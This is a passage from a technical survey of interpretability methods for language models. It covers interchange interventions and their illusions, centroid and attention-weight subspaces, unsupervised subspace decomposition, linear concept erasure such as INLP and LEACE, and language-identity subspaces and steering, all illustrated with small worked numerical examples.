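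The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of normal activations that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In the small network, the patched activation should look like (5, 0, 5). All three patches give an output of 5, but the squared distance from that point is 24 after patching along v, 16 after patching the third unit, and 0 after patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The penalty therefore steers training toward the direction in which the activations vary naturally.

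On the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut a measure of distance between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on groups of classes left out of training, though the researchers showed this only in synthetic tasks. They caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden route, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

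### Why the map has to be linear

Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy need not identify one subspace. In the small network, a direction (a, b, c) of length one makes the output equal the donor's whenever

(a + c)(2b + c) = 1

Infinitely many directions satisfy this equation, including v, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and the third unit. The third unit and v are even perpendicular. More data wouldn't distinguish these directions, because they all predict the same output for every pair of inputs.

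Allowing a non-linear map makes the problem much worse. DAS belongs to the framework of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if interventions on matching parts of the two have matching effects. The definition doesn't require the map between network and algorithm to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under what they consider reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

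Dalton's failed search for a carry in Olmo helps show why. Suppose each addition problem produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map could identify the problem from its activation, calculate the carry, and present it as a separate coordinate. After we change that coordinate, the inverse map could return an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The test would succeed even if Olmo never computes a carry, because the map would have calculated it instead.

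A linear map can only rotate and rescale the activations, so it can't perform such a calculation. If it succeeds on new inputs, the information must already have been arranged in a simple way. But as in Dalton's search, we may miss a non-linear variable. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, once we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy. Requiring a linear map avoids the trivial matches, but it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which the patching experiment doesn't test.

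### How far centroid subspaces are exposed

The illusion depends on a dormant direction, and the centroid method excludes such directions. In the small network, the centroids for different inputs lie along (1, 0, 1), so the second unit is always zero. In general, if the average activation along a direction does not change with the feature, that direction is perpendicular to every difference between centroids, and therefore to the centroid subspace. Sampling error can add a small component along a dormant direction, but the method does not push that error towards directions that affect the output.

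A stronger result holds for the output matrix of an MLP. If the MLP's average output is the same for every value of the feature, the matrix maps the differences between centroids, and therefore the whole centroid subspace, to zero. Patching in that subspace then can't change the MLP's output. The output of GPT-2's layer 8 MLP does depend slightly on the order of the names, so a centroid patch should have some effect. But we would expect it to be close to the −8% from patching the whole MLP activation, not the 46.7% that DAS achieved.

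Probe directions are less protected, although their training doesn't use the model's output either. In the earlier example with two values, a step along the LDA direction also shifted a coordinate that the feature doesn't affect. If later layers use that coordinate for another purpose, a patch along the LDA direction could change the output the way a patch through a dormant unit does.

Centroid patches can still create abnormal activations when the next step is non-linear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with two activations per class:

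- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One hidden unit adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is not positive for any of these four activations. Adding the mean difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. No other unit is active, so this one alone changes the class from B to A.

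If we copy a class A activation's coordinate along the mean difference into each class B activation, instead of adding the whole difference, the hidden unit stays at 0 for both class B activations. The patch then changes the class of (0, 0, 1, 1) through units that class A normally uses, and leaves the class of (0, 0, 1, 0) unchanged.

If researchers compute centroid subspaces at many layers and ranks and report the one with the largest effect, the model's output can also indirectly influence which subspace they report. They would be choosing among perhaps a few hundred candidates, whereas DAS can adjust 3,072 numbers to find a single direction in GPT-2's MLP. Choosing the layer and rank on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another would remove most of this bias.

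## Token identity: subspaces from attention weights and from unlabelled activations

Centroids work best for a feature with few values and many examples of each. Token identity has tens of thousands of values, one per vocabulary entry, and most are rare. Researchers have therefore looked for its subspace in the weights of the attention heads that copy tokens and in the shape of unlabelled activations. More recently, researchers have proposed taking a feature's direction from the activation of a single word.

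### Why averaging breaks down

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives typical sizes of 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 4,000 dimensions for the residual stream. The limit of K − 1 dimensions kept the subspace for seven weekdays to at most six dimensions, but 50,000 token centroids can span the whole residual stream. We would have to keep only the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that later layers use to tell tokens apart.

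Most of the centroids would also be very noisy. Suppose a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of words. A million tokens of text would then contain the most common token about 88,000 times, the 10,000th about nine times, and half of the vocabulary fewer than four times each. If a token's activations have unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, a centroid computed from nine examples would be at a distance of about 21 from the true mean.

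None of this matters at the input, because the embedding matrix already has one exact vector per token. Later layers are harder because they mix in context and may move or delete the token's identity.

More text would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't separate a token's spelling from its meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives the example of "boat", which names a vehicle that floats and is also a lowercase word that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". Nearly every occurrence of "boat" has both the spelling and the meaning, so its centroid reflects both. Balancing the data can't fix this, because there are almost no examples of the spelling without the meaning.

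### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

Attention heads offer a way to separate the two, because some heads copy exact tokens and others copy meanings. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and later reaches "w" again. A token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely to come next. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other heads that attend to the end of the word and copy the word as a unit. They call these concept induction heads, and they scored every head in four models for both roles:

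1. Write some random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing". Then repeat the random tokens and add the word's first token, "w".
2. Make a second prompt in which other random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the second prompt, but at the last random token before the final "w", replace one head's output with its output from the first prompt.
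4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after "w". The average rise over 1,024 names is the head's concept score.

The model is about to predict "w" at the patched position, so a head that copies only the next token would promote "w". A head that promotes "ax" one step early probably carries more of the word. For the token score, random tokens replace the word, and the score is the rise in the probability of the first one. Some heads also promoted the second of two random tokens, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names, so the concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

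The scores of individual heads are tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the second best. The order of the lower-ranked heads therefore depends on very small differences, and intervening on many heads at once gives better evidence.

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a second list to complete. When they replaced the outputs of the top concept heads in Llama-2-7b with their averages, the model got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When they did the same to the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense well but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either intervention, since both kinds of head can copy them. When they removed 32 token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it had been asked to repeat. The separation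 was weaker for single-token words, and the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

They also patched the outputs of the concept heads from a prompt translating Spanish into Italian into a prompt translating Japanese into Chinese. The model then translated the word from the first prompt into Chinese. The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 heads, the same number that the later study of vector arithmetic used.

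### From heads to a matrix

An attention head in Llama-2-7b uses a value matrix V to reduce an activation from 4,096 dimensions to 128, and an output matrix O to map the result back to 4,096. The product OV describes what the head would copy from a token if it attended only to that token. OV is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but its rank is at most 128 because V's output has only 128 dimensions.

The same thing happens in three dimensions with a head that has only one internal number. The head computes this number as the dot product of the activation h with V = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and O writes twice the number to the third coordinate. For h = (5, 0, 2), the internal number is 3 and the head writes (0, 0, 6). Moving h at right angles to V doesn't change this output. The head's matrix therefore defines two subspaces, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to, and the activation holds the information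 in the one it reads from.

Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the top 80 heads of one kind:

L = Σ OV

They then multiplied activations by L, using one matrix for the concept heads and another for the token heads. If all the heads were in one layer, Lh would be the sum of what they copy from h. But the 80 heads come from different layers, so the model never computes this sum, and only experiments can show whether it is useful.

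Adding the matrices can also lose information. If a second head in the small example reads the same direction from h but writes −2 times the number, the two matrices add up to zero and the direction is lost. Stacking the value matrices on top of one another would keep it.

Each matrix has low rank, but the sum is full-rank. This is unsurprising, since 80 heads with 128 dimensions each supply up to 10,240 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. L stretches some directions and shrinks others, but because it is full-rank, it doesn't strictly project onto a subspace.

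### Vector arithmetic as a test

To test the two matrices, Feucht and colleagues returned to the word analogies of early word embeddings. They gave Llama-2-7b each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", and took the activation at the word's last token. If L isolates meaning, then

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

should be closer to L·Beijing than to any other word in the task. With the concept heads, the nearest neighbour was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw activations. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when it answered the same questions after five worked examples.

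The token heads did best on tasks that change a word's spelling, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token heads, perhaps because these forms reflect agreement more than meaning. Present participles were harder than capital cities, and the wrong answer was often one of the words already in the sum.

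Some relations can't pass this test however well the model represents them, so failure on them is not evidence against the subspace. If "possible" minus "impossible" must equal "impossible" minus "possible", the two words must have the same vector. If every word must have the same offset from its first letter, all words that start with "r" must have the same vector.

As a control, Feucht and colleagues tried the sum over all heads, which also stretches and shrinks directions. The selected heads did better on all tasks except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, so the choice of heads matters.

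They then set all but the largest singular values of each matrix to zero. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. This shows that 256 dimensions are enough, but is weaker evidence that the information is concentrated in those 256. Projecting a set of points onto 256 random directions typically changes the distances between them, after rescaling, by only about 4%, so a random selection from the outputs of L might have done nearly as well. Comparing with random directions would settle this.

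The nearest-neighbour test also measures only what we can read from Lh, not whether the model uses the 256 dimensions. The model is more likely to use these directions than a probe's, since they come from weights that the model uses, and removing the heads damages the relevant kind of copying. But the heads could depend on a small part of the subspace, and other components could read the token from elsewhere. To test whether the model uses the subspace, one could replace the activation for "code" with the activation for "dance" along only the 256 directions that the token matrix reads, and check whether the model later copies "dance". The same patch with the concept matrix should change a translation but leave the copying of nonsense intact.

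### Splitting the space without labels

The weight-based method requires knowing what the relevant heads do. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, find subspaces without using labels or attention heads. They assume that a model's features come in groups whose members exclude one another. For instance, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". The members of a group can therefore share a few dimensions without interfering. Features from different groups often occur together, so they need separate dimensions.

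Their method, neighbour distance minimization, learns a rotation R of the whole activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each activation and each block, it finds the other activation whose coordinates in that block are most similar. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the average distance between these neighbours.

An example with two features, each with two values, shows why this could work. The first feature sets the first coordinate to 1 or −1 and the second does the same to the second coordinate, so the possible activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With one coordinate per block, every activation shares its value in each block with another activation, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the values in the first block to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Two of the four now have their nearest neighbour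 1.41 away, and the average distance rises to 0.71. A block that mixes two features has to hold every combination of their values, which spreads the points out.

The more general argument uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The distance to the nearest neighbour gives an estimate of it. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the blocks also lowers

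total correlation = sum of the blocks' entropies − entropy of the whole

which is zero only if the blocks are independent. The link is approximate, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and the training loss uses the distance itself.

The number and size of the blocks also have to come from the data. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with blocks of 32 dimensions and regularly measured the mutual information between them, or how much one block reveals about another. They merged pairs with high values and continued training. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, this procedure gave two blocks of six dimensions, one per group. With 160 and 400 features, the partition was only close to correct, because training sometimes got stuck.

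Because the method looks for independence, it should separate the current token from the previous one or from the topic. But we shouldn't expect it to separate a token's spelling from its meaning, because the token largely determines both. Separating those requires something like the copying heads, which distinguish the two by how the model uses them.

### What the blocks contain

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took an activation, searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in a similar direction within the block, and looked for what the texts had in common. For the word "a" in a passage about a software licence, four of the blocks after GPT-2's fifth layer matched it with other occurrences of "a", with tokens that follow "under", with tokens near position 118, and with texts about licences. The 11 blocks at this layer divided the 768 dimensions as follows:

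| Content | Blocks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or last few tokens | 5 | 512 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Whether the current token is a repeat | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

Token identity is therefore spread across several blocks. One block of 96 dimensions mostly encodes the exact current token, but four others also describe the most recent tokens, at different levels of detail. Even the block for repeats encodes the current token when there is no repetition. Either GPT-2 stores several overlapping descriptions of the recent text, or the method has failed to separate them.

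### Tests on known circuits and larger models

Huang and Hahn tested whether each piece of information is concentrated in one block, using two tasks with known circuits in GPT-2 Small. One is the indirect object task from the previous section. In the other, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. They patched one block at a time from a prompt with a different value and compared the effects across blocks with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and 12/13, or about 0.92, if one block out of 13 has the entire effect.

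On the year task, patching one 64-dimensional block reduced the total probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points. The next most effective of the 13 blocks reduced it by 5.4, and the Gini coefficient was 0.72. The result was even clearer in the test for the previous token, where one block lowered the logit gap between the two names by 3.60 and no other lowered it by more than 0.03.

| Partition | Previous token | Repeated name at the last token | Average |
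|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two orders | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Clusters of dictionary features | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Neighbour distance minimization | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The average covers five tests and includes versions that adjust for each block's dimensions and variance. Without those adjustments, the method was worse than clusters of dictionary features at isolating the repeated name, which is also a token's identity. Its score of 0.50 is below the 0.6 that Huang and Hahn consider satisfactory. No test patched the block for the current token to change that token, so the evidence for that block comes only from reading it.

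They chose the reported partition from 24 settings by its score on these same tests, which probably inflates the 0.71. That selection doesn't explain the advantage over the dictionary features, though, because their 0.56 is also the best of several settings, and 22 of the 24 partitions scored higher than that.

The choice of text is more worrying for reliability. The average fell from 0.71 to about 0.6 when the activations came from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of blocks would show which blocks are stable.

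As with centroids, the patching illusion is less of a concern than with DAS, because the training doesn't use the model's output. A split along the illusory direction from the previous section would also produce two strongly dependent blocks, which the method is designed to avoid.

In larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts the model has learned, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed by the same sentence without its last word. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. They then patched from a prompt with an invented name in both sentences, for which the model had learned no facts. Patching a single block of 256 of the 1,536 dimensions made Qwen give the answer from the text every time. When the prompt they patched from had an invented name only in the first sentence, so that the second sentence no longer matched the false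 statement, patching the same block had no effect. A block of 64 dimensions showed the opposite pattern. They found similarly selective blocks in Gemma-2-2B, while random rotations and principal components mostly gave blocks that affected both kinds of answer.

These results show that the two routes to an answer depend on partly separate dimensions, but not what those dimensions hold. Both donors changed the name, and the patches covered every token position, so a block might hold the name the model uses to look up a fact rather than the fact itself. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this ambiguity. They also again chose the best of several settings.

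### A direction from a single token

Saurez and colleagues propose a much simpler method, based on their claim that the activation for the token "France" points in the direction of the France feature. A researcher could then find that feature in any text by projecting the text's activations onto this direction. If the claim is right, researchers could get thousands of feature directions from token identity without any labels.

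They derive a theorem that any feature a later layer reads through a linear map lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. The theorem establishes a fixed direction for reading the feature, which is a filter in the sense of the second section, but it doesn't show that the activation for one example of the feature points along that direction. If a later layer reads a feature with weights w, all activations with the same value of the feature must give the same dot product with w, but they can differ in every direction orthogonal to w. For example, with w = (1, 0), the activations (2, 5) and (2, −5) both give 2, yet the cosine between them is −0.72.

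The step from the theorem to the token has a similar gap. The theorem states that the token's activation is proportional to the feature's direction. The proof shows only that the activation is the sum of that direction and a remainder, which it assumes is small for tokens that mainly express one feature. But the activation for "France" also encodes its spelling and that it is a country. In practice, Saurez and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the average activation over all the class tokens, here the names of the countries being compared. The result is a centred centroid estimated from one example per class.

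Their experiments support a weaker claim. For each attention head in Llama-3-8B, they compared the output for a class token with the average output for descriptions that don't name the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The token's output was more similar to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86.0–97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset. (The paper also gives this range as 89.6–98.6%.) We would expect about half by chance. A head passes this test even if the right class is only slightly ahead, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the outputs for the token and the descriptions point in nearly the same direction.

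They also assigned each description to the class whose centred token vector gave the largest projection. In Llama-3-8B, this was correct for 84% of animals, 83% of countries and 52% of emotions, where guessing would give 17–20%. These figures are for the best head on each task, and finding that head requires labelled examples. Llama's accuracy is too high for this selection to explain. In GPT-2 Small, the best head reached only 17% on emotions and 20% on authors, below the 22% or so expected from the best of 144 heads guessing at random among six classes on 300 examples.

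In another experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy without arranging the numbers in a circle, and a linear probe reached only about 20%. In other runs, a circle appeared and the probe worked. This supports the idea that a linear output layer favours representations that are easy to read linearly, but it provides little evidence on whether a token's own vector is the right direction to use.

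All of the tests on language models classify activations without changing them. A causal test could start from a prompt that describes Italy without naming it and asks for the capital. Adding the activation for "France" minus the activation for "Italy" at the end of the description should change the answer from Rome to Paris. Repeating the test with the difference between the two countries' centroids, each averaged over many descriptions, would show how much is lost by using a single token.

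## Language identity: what remains after a subspace is removed

Most interventions so far tested whether a subspace holds enough of a feature to change the model's output. To test whether it holds all of the feature, researchers remove the subspace and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe can still predict the feature, the subspace was incomplete. Language identity suits this test because it has few values, and translations provide the same content in every language.

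### Deleting the probe's direction or the centroid difference

The two-value example from the second section had means (0, 0) and (2, 0), and noise with covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The best probe direction was (1, −0.8), which is tilted away from the centroid difference because it also cancels noise.

In the earlier example, deleting the original probe's direction leaves every activation on a line along (0.8, 1), and a new probe is still right 68% of the time. Deleting the centroid difference instead leaves only the second coordinate, which has the same distribution for both values of the feature, so a new probe can do no better than 50%.

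A frozen probe, which is trained before the deletion and left unchanged, would not have revealed this difference. Once we delete the direction it uses, it gives every activation the same score and its accuracy drops to 50%, even though the feature is still readable. Only a retrained probe, which is trained after the deletion, tests completeness.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) handles the leftover information by repeating the deletion. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, trains another on the remainder, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value. In the two-value example, the second round would delete the direction (0.8, 1) and leave nothing, so the second coordinate would be lost even though it never depended on the feature.

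INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights can point well away from the centroid difference. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain this for the support vector machine, whose weights depend mostly on the activations nearest the boundary. Their method, mean projection, removes the centroid difference instead. One such projection made gender unreadable in word embeddings, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP needs more projections when a feature has more values. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erasing 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT took 779 projections with INLP and 41 with mean projection. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9% with INLP, but only to 79% with mean projection.

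### When a linear probe has nothing left to read

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can beat the best constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the feature. The best constant guess ignores the activation and always predicts the overall frequencies of the values.

One half of the proof shows that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if all the centroids coincide. The probe's average output for each value equals its output at that value's centroid, so the average output is the same for every value. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average output, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the probe. The other half shows that whenever two centroids differ, some set of weights gives a lower cross-entropy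 than the best constant guess.

The rule covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to accuracy. Suppose 90% of the activations for one value are at 1 and the rest are at −9, while 90% of those for the other value are at −1 and the rest are at 9. Both centroids are at 0, so logistic regression would learn a weight of zero. Yet a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the activations correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures how well a probe's scores rank examples of one value above those of the other.

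Non-linear probes may also find information that linear probes can't. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could no longer distinguish male-associated words from female-associated ones, but a small neural network still did so with 85% accuracy.

The rule also applies only to the data whose centroids coincide. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender can be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses. Naowarat and colleagues point out that LEACE guarantees complete removal when the same data are used to fit the subspace and train the probe, so they used separate sets.

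### What LEACE changes

Many edits make the centroids coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the activations least. It replaces an activation x with

x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means that it removes their correlations and gives them equal variance in every direction. P projects onto the span of the differences between the whitened centroids, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Among all edits that consist of a linear map and a constant shift and make the centroids coincide, LEACE has the smallest mean squared distance between the old and new activations.

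With two values, LEACE reads the activation with the probe's weights and subtracts the result along the centroid difference. If both values are equally common in our example, μ is (1, 0) and the edit turns (x₁, x₂) into

(1 + 0.8x₂, x₂)

Mean projection around μ would give (1, x₂). Both edits make the centroids coincide, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts. LEACE's mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for mean projection.

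Belrose and colleagues measured how much this matters in language models by erasing part of speech from the input to every layer. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and orthogonally projecting out the directions in which the centroids differ raised it to 3.24. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69.

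The orthogonal deletion also removes everything a linear probe could use, so its extra damage probably comes from changes to other features. Some of the damage may come from the offset, since this deletion had no constant term. A researcher who used only the orthogonal version would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

### Eleven languages and two sets of problems

*Beyond Accuracy* applies the retrained-probe test to language subspaces in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the subspaces from 7,500 MATH competition problems in English and their machine translations into ten other languages. They then removed the subspaces from activations on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that professionals had translated into the same languages. All activations came from the last token of the prompt.

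They built one subspace from the eleven language centroids, which span at most ten dimensions once centred. They built another by subtracting each problem's average over its translations and applying PCA to the individual activations, as described in the second section. As controls, they used random directions and ordinary PCA, which used no language labels.

The probes were trained on 200 of the MGSM problems and tested on the other 50, in five rotations, with all translations of a problem on the same side. Before any deletion, they identified the language every time. After the researchers deleted ten dimensions at one middle layer, the frozen probes had these accuracies:

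| Model | Language centroids | PCA within problems | PCA without labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retrained probes scored about 100% in every one of these cases, and never below 99.7% at any layer, rank or strength the researchers tried.

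Removing directions found without language labels disrupted the frozen probes about as much as removing the language subspaces did, so a frozen probe's failure is weak evidence that the removed directions were specific to language.

The researchers deleted the subspaces around zero, and this choice of offset may explain part of the disruption. Suppose we add 10 to the second coordinate of every activation in the two-value example. The probe's weights stay at (1, −0.8), but its threshold moves from 1 to −7. If we then set the second coordinate to zero, nearly every activation scores far above −7, so the frozen probe classifies nearly all of them the same way and its accuracy falls to 50%. This happens even though the deleted coordinate's mean doesn't depend on the feature, and a retrained probe would still reach 84%. Setting the coordinate to its mean instead of zero would avoid this failure.

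The frozen probe's accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the researchers deleted more dimensions. In R1-Distill, the probe scored 92.5% after they deleted ten dimensions of the within-problem subspace and 99.5% after they deleted 100.

### Testing the explanation against the theorem

*Beyond Accuracy* attributes the retrained probes' success to information outside the deleted subspaces, and concludes that neither subspace captures all the information about language. That is true of the MGSM activations. But the probes could not have succeeded if the centroid subspace had been deleted from the MATH activations used to fit it. Ten dimensions can contain every difference between eleven centroids, so this deletion would move all eleven MATH centroids to the same point. By the theorem, logistic regression on the resulting activations can't beat a constant guess.

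This guarantee doesn't cover the other settings. At lower ranks, some centroid differences remain. The within-problem subspace might not contain all of them, even at rank ten. Partial deletion only shrinks the activations along the subspace, and a retrained probe can undo that with larger weights.

Sampling error in the MATH centroids could explain why language was still readable on MGSM after the complete deletion. The languages may also differ along other directions in the new problems.

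We can estimate the effect of sampling error if the activations in every language follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and each centroid averages 7,500 problems. Measured against the noise in each direction, the error in the difference between two centroids then has a typical length of

√(2 × 3,584 / 7,500) ≈ 0.98

On new problems from the same source, the deletion would leave a true difference of at most about this length. With a difference that small, even an ideal probe could tell two languages apart only about 69% of the time, and choosing among eleven would be harder, so sampling error is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 99.7%.

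The change of dataset is a better explanation. The problems differ in difficulty and probably in vocabulary, and machines translated one set while professionals translated the other. Even small shifts could be enough. If two languages differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent directions outside the subspace, an ideal probe can tell them apart with 99.9% accuracy.

Another measurement in the study fits this explanation. The researchers took the difference between a problem's activations in two languages and measured how much of its squared length lay in the centroid subspace. At the layers where it was lowest, this share was 42–59% on new MATH problems and 24–45% on MGSM. They had fitted the subspace for the MATH measurement on half as many problems, which should have lowered the MATH share. But the activation differences also vary from problem to problem, so the lower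 share on MGSM doesn't directly measure how far the centroids moved.

The study therefore shows that a language subspace found on one dataset can be incomplete on another. It doesn't show that a linear probe could find language identity outside the centroid subspace within a single dataset. The incompleteness is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to remove language identity from a model, because the removal has to work on new text.

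The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by fitting the subspace on half of the MATH problems and retraining the probes on the other half. They had already split the problems this way to measure squared lengths. Sampling error alone should then let a probe separate two languages at most about 75% of the time. Fitting the subspace on 200 MGSM problems wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because the sampling error would be about 6 noise units, enough for an ideal probe to separate two languages almost perfectly.

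### Better answers in the wrong language

The probes also don't show whether the model uses the remaining information, because the edited activations were never passed to later layers. Early studies of language subspaces mostly described the geometry of multilingual activations, and researchers later edited the subspaces to change what models write. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed that language-specific variation in the middle layers interferes with reasoning. They weakened the centroid subspace there and restored it in higher layers. Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models they tested, for example from 69.8% to 70.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they removed more of the subspace, the models increasingly answered in English.

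*Beyond Accuracy* reports 37 versions of this intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, and counts how often an answer was both correct and in the language of the problem:

| Edit | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten centroid dimensions (highest accuracy) | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One centroid dimension (highest on both) | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

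Twelve versions raised accuracy, but only three raised the share of answers that met both conditions. The best of these gained 1.6 percentage points, though the researchers caution that they chose and evaluated it on the same 250 problems.

The length limit may also have contributed to the gains in accuracy. Answers were capped at 512 tokens, and without any edit, 79% of the Telugu answers and 37% of the Bengali ones reached the cap. English usually needs fewer tokens, so a model that switches to English may score higher simply because more of its answers fit within the limit.

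The researchers obtained similar gains without editing activations, by leaving each problem in its own language but giving the worked examples and the answer cue in English. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy over nine languages by 1.8 points but lowered the share of answers in the requested language by 65 points. For GLM-Z1, they also added an instruction to answer in the problem's language. This restored answers in that language, and accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.8% for a prompt entirely in the problem's language. However, the share of answers that were both correct and in the problem's language rose from 70.4% to 72.5% with one random seed and fell from 73.8% to 72.0% with another.

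These results show that higher accuracy alone is weak evidence that the edit removed interference with reasoning. They don't refute Zhao and colleagues, who tuned the strength of the edit separately for each language and reported that Qwen2.5-7B also kept to the requested language more often.

### An axis chosen for readability

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether a direction that separates two languages also controls which one the model writes. The models were Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the language pairs were English with Chinese and English with Spanish. At each layer, Srivastav applied PCA to activations from 20,000 sentence pairs and kept 150 components. The language axis was the component with the largest Cohen's d, the distance between the two languages' means divided by the standard deviation within a language.

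Adding a large enough step along this axis often changed the output language. At layer 18 of Qwen, a step five times the average distance between the languages turned English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% after a random step of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% after a random step. Random steps caused more language switching in Llama's late layers, so the evidence for a specific direction is weaker there.

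Srivastav chose the most readable component at every layer, but the effect of steering with it varied greatly between layers. Steering from English to Chinese was very difficult at layer 12 of Qwen and worked well at layers 17 to 23. At layer 24, the last one, steering produced Chinese easily, but the output often collapsed into repetition. Steering towards Spanish worked best at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

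Removing the axis in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at the usual 89%. Removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. How well a feature can be read at a layer is therefore a poor guide to whether an intervention there will work. Belrose and colleagues found the same mismatch in BERT, where erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11, although linear probes for it were most accurate at earlier layers.

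The rule for choosing the axis may be one reason why Srivastav's most successful steps were often two or three times the average distance. In the two-value example, the principal components are (1, 0.55) and (0.55, −1). The means are 1.35 standard deviations apart along the first and 1.71 along the second, so the rule selects the second, which is 61 degrees from the centroid difference. A step that covers the distance between the means on this axis moves an activation only 24% of the way from one centroid to the other. Real language axes may be better aligned with the centroid difference, since they came from the 150 components with the most variance.

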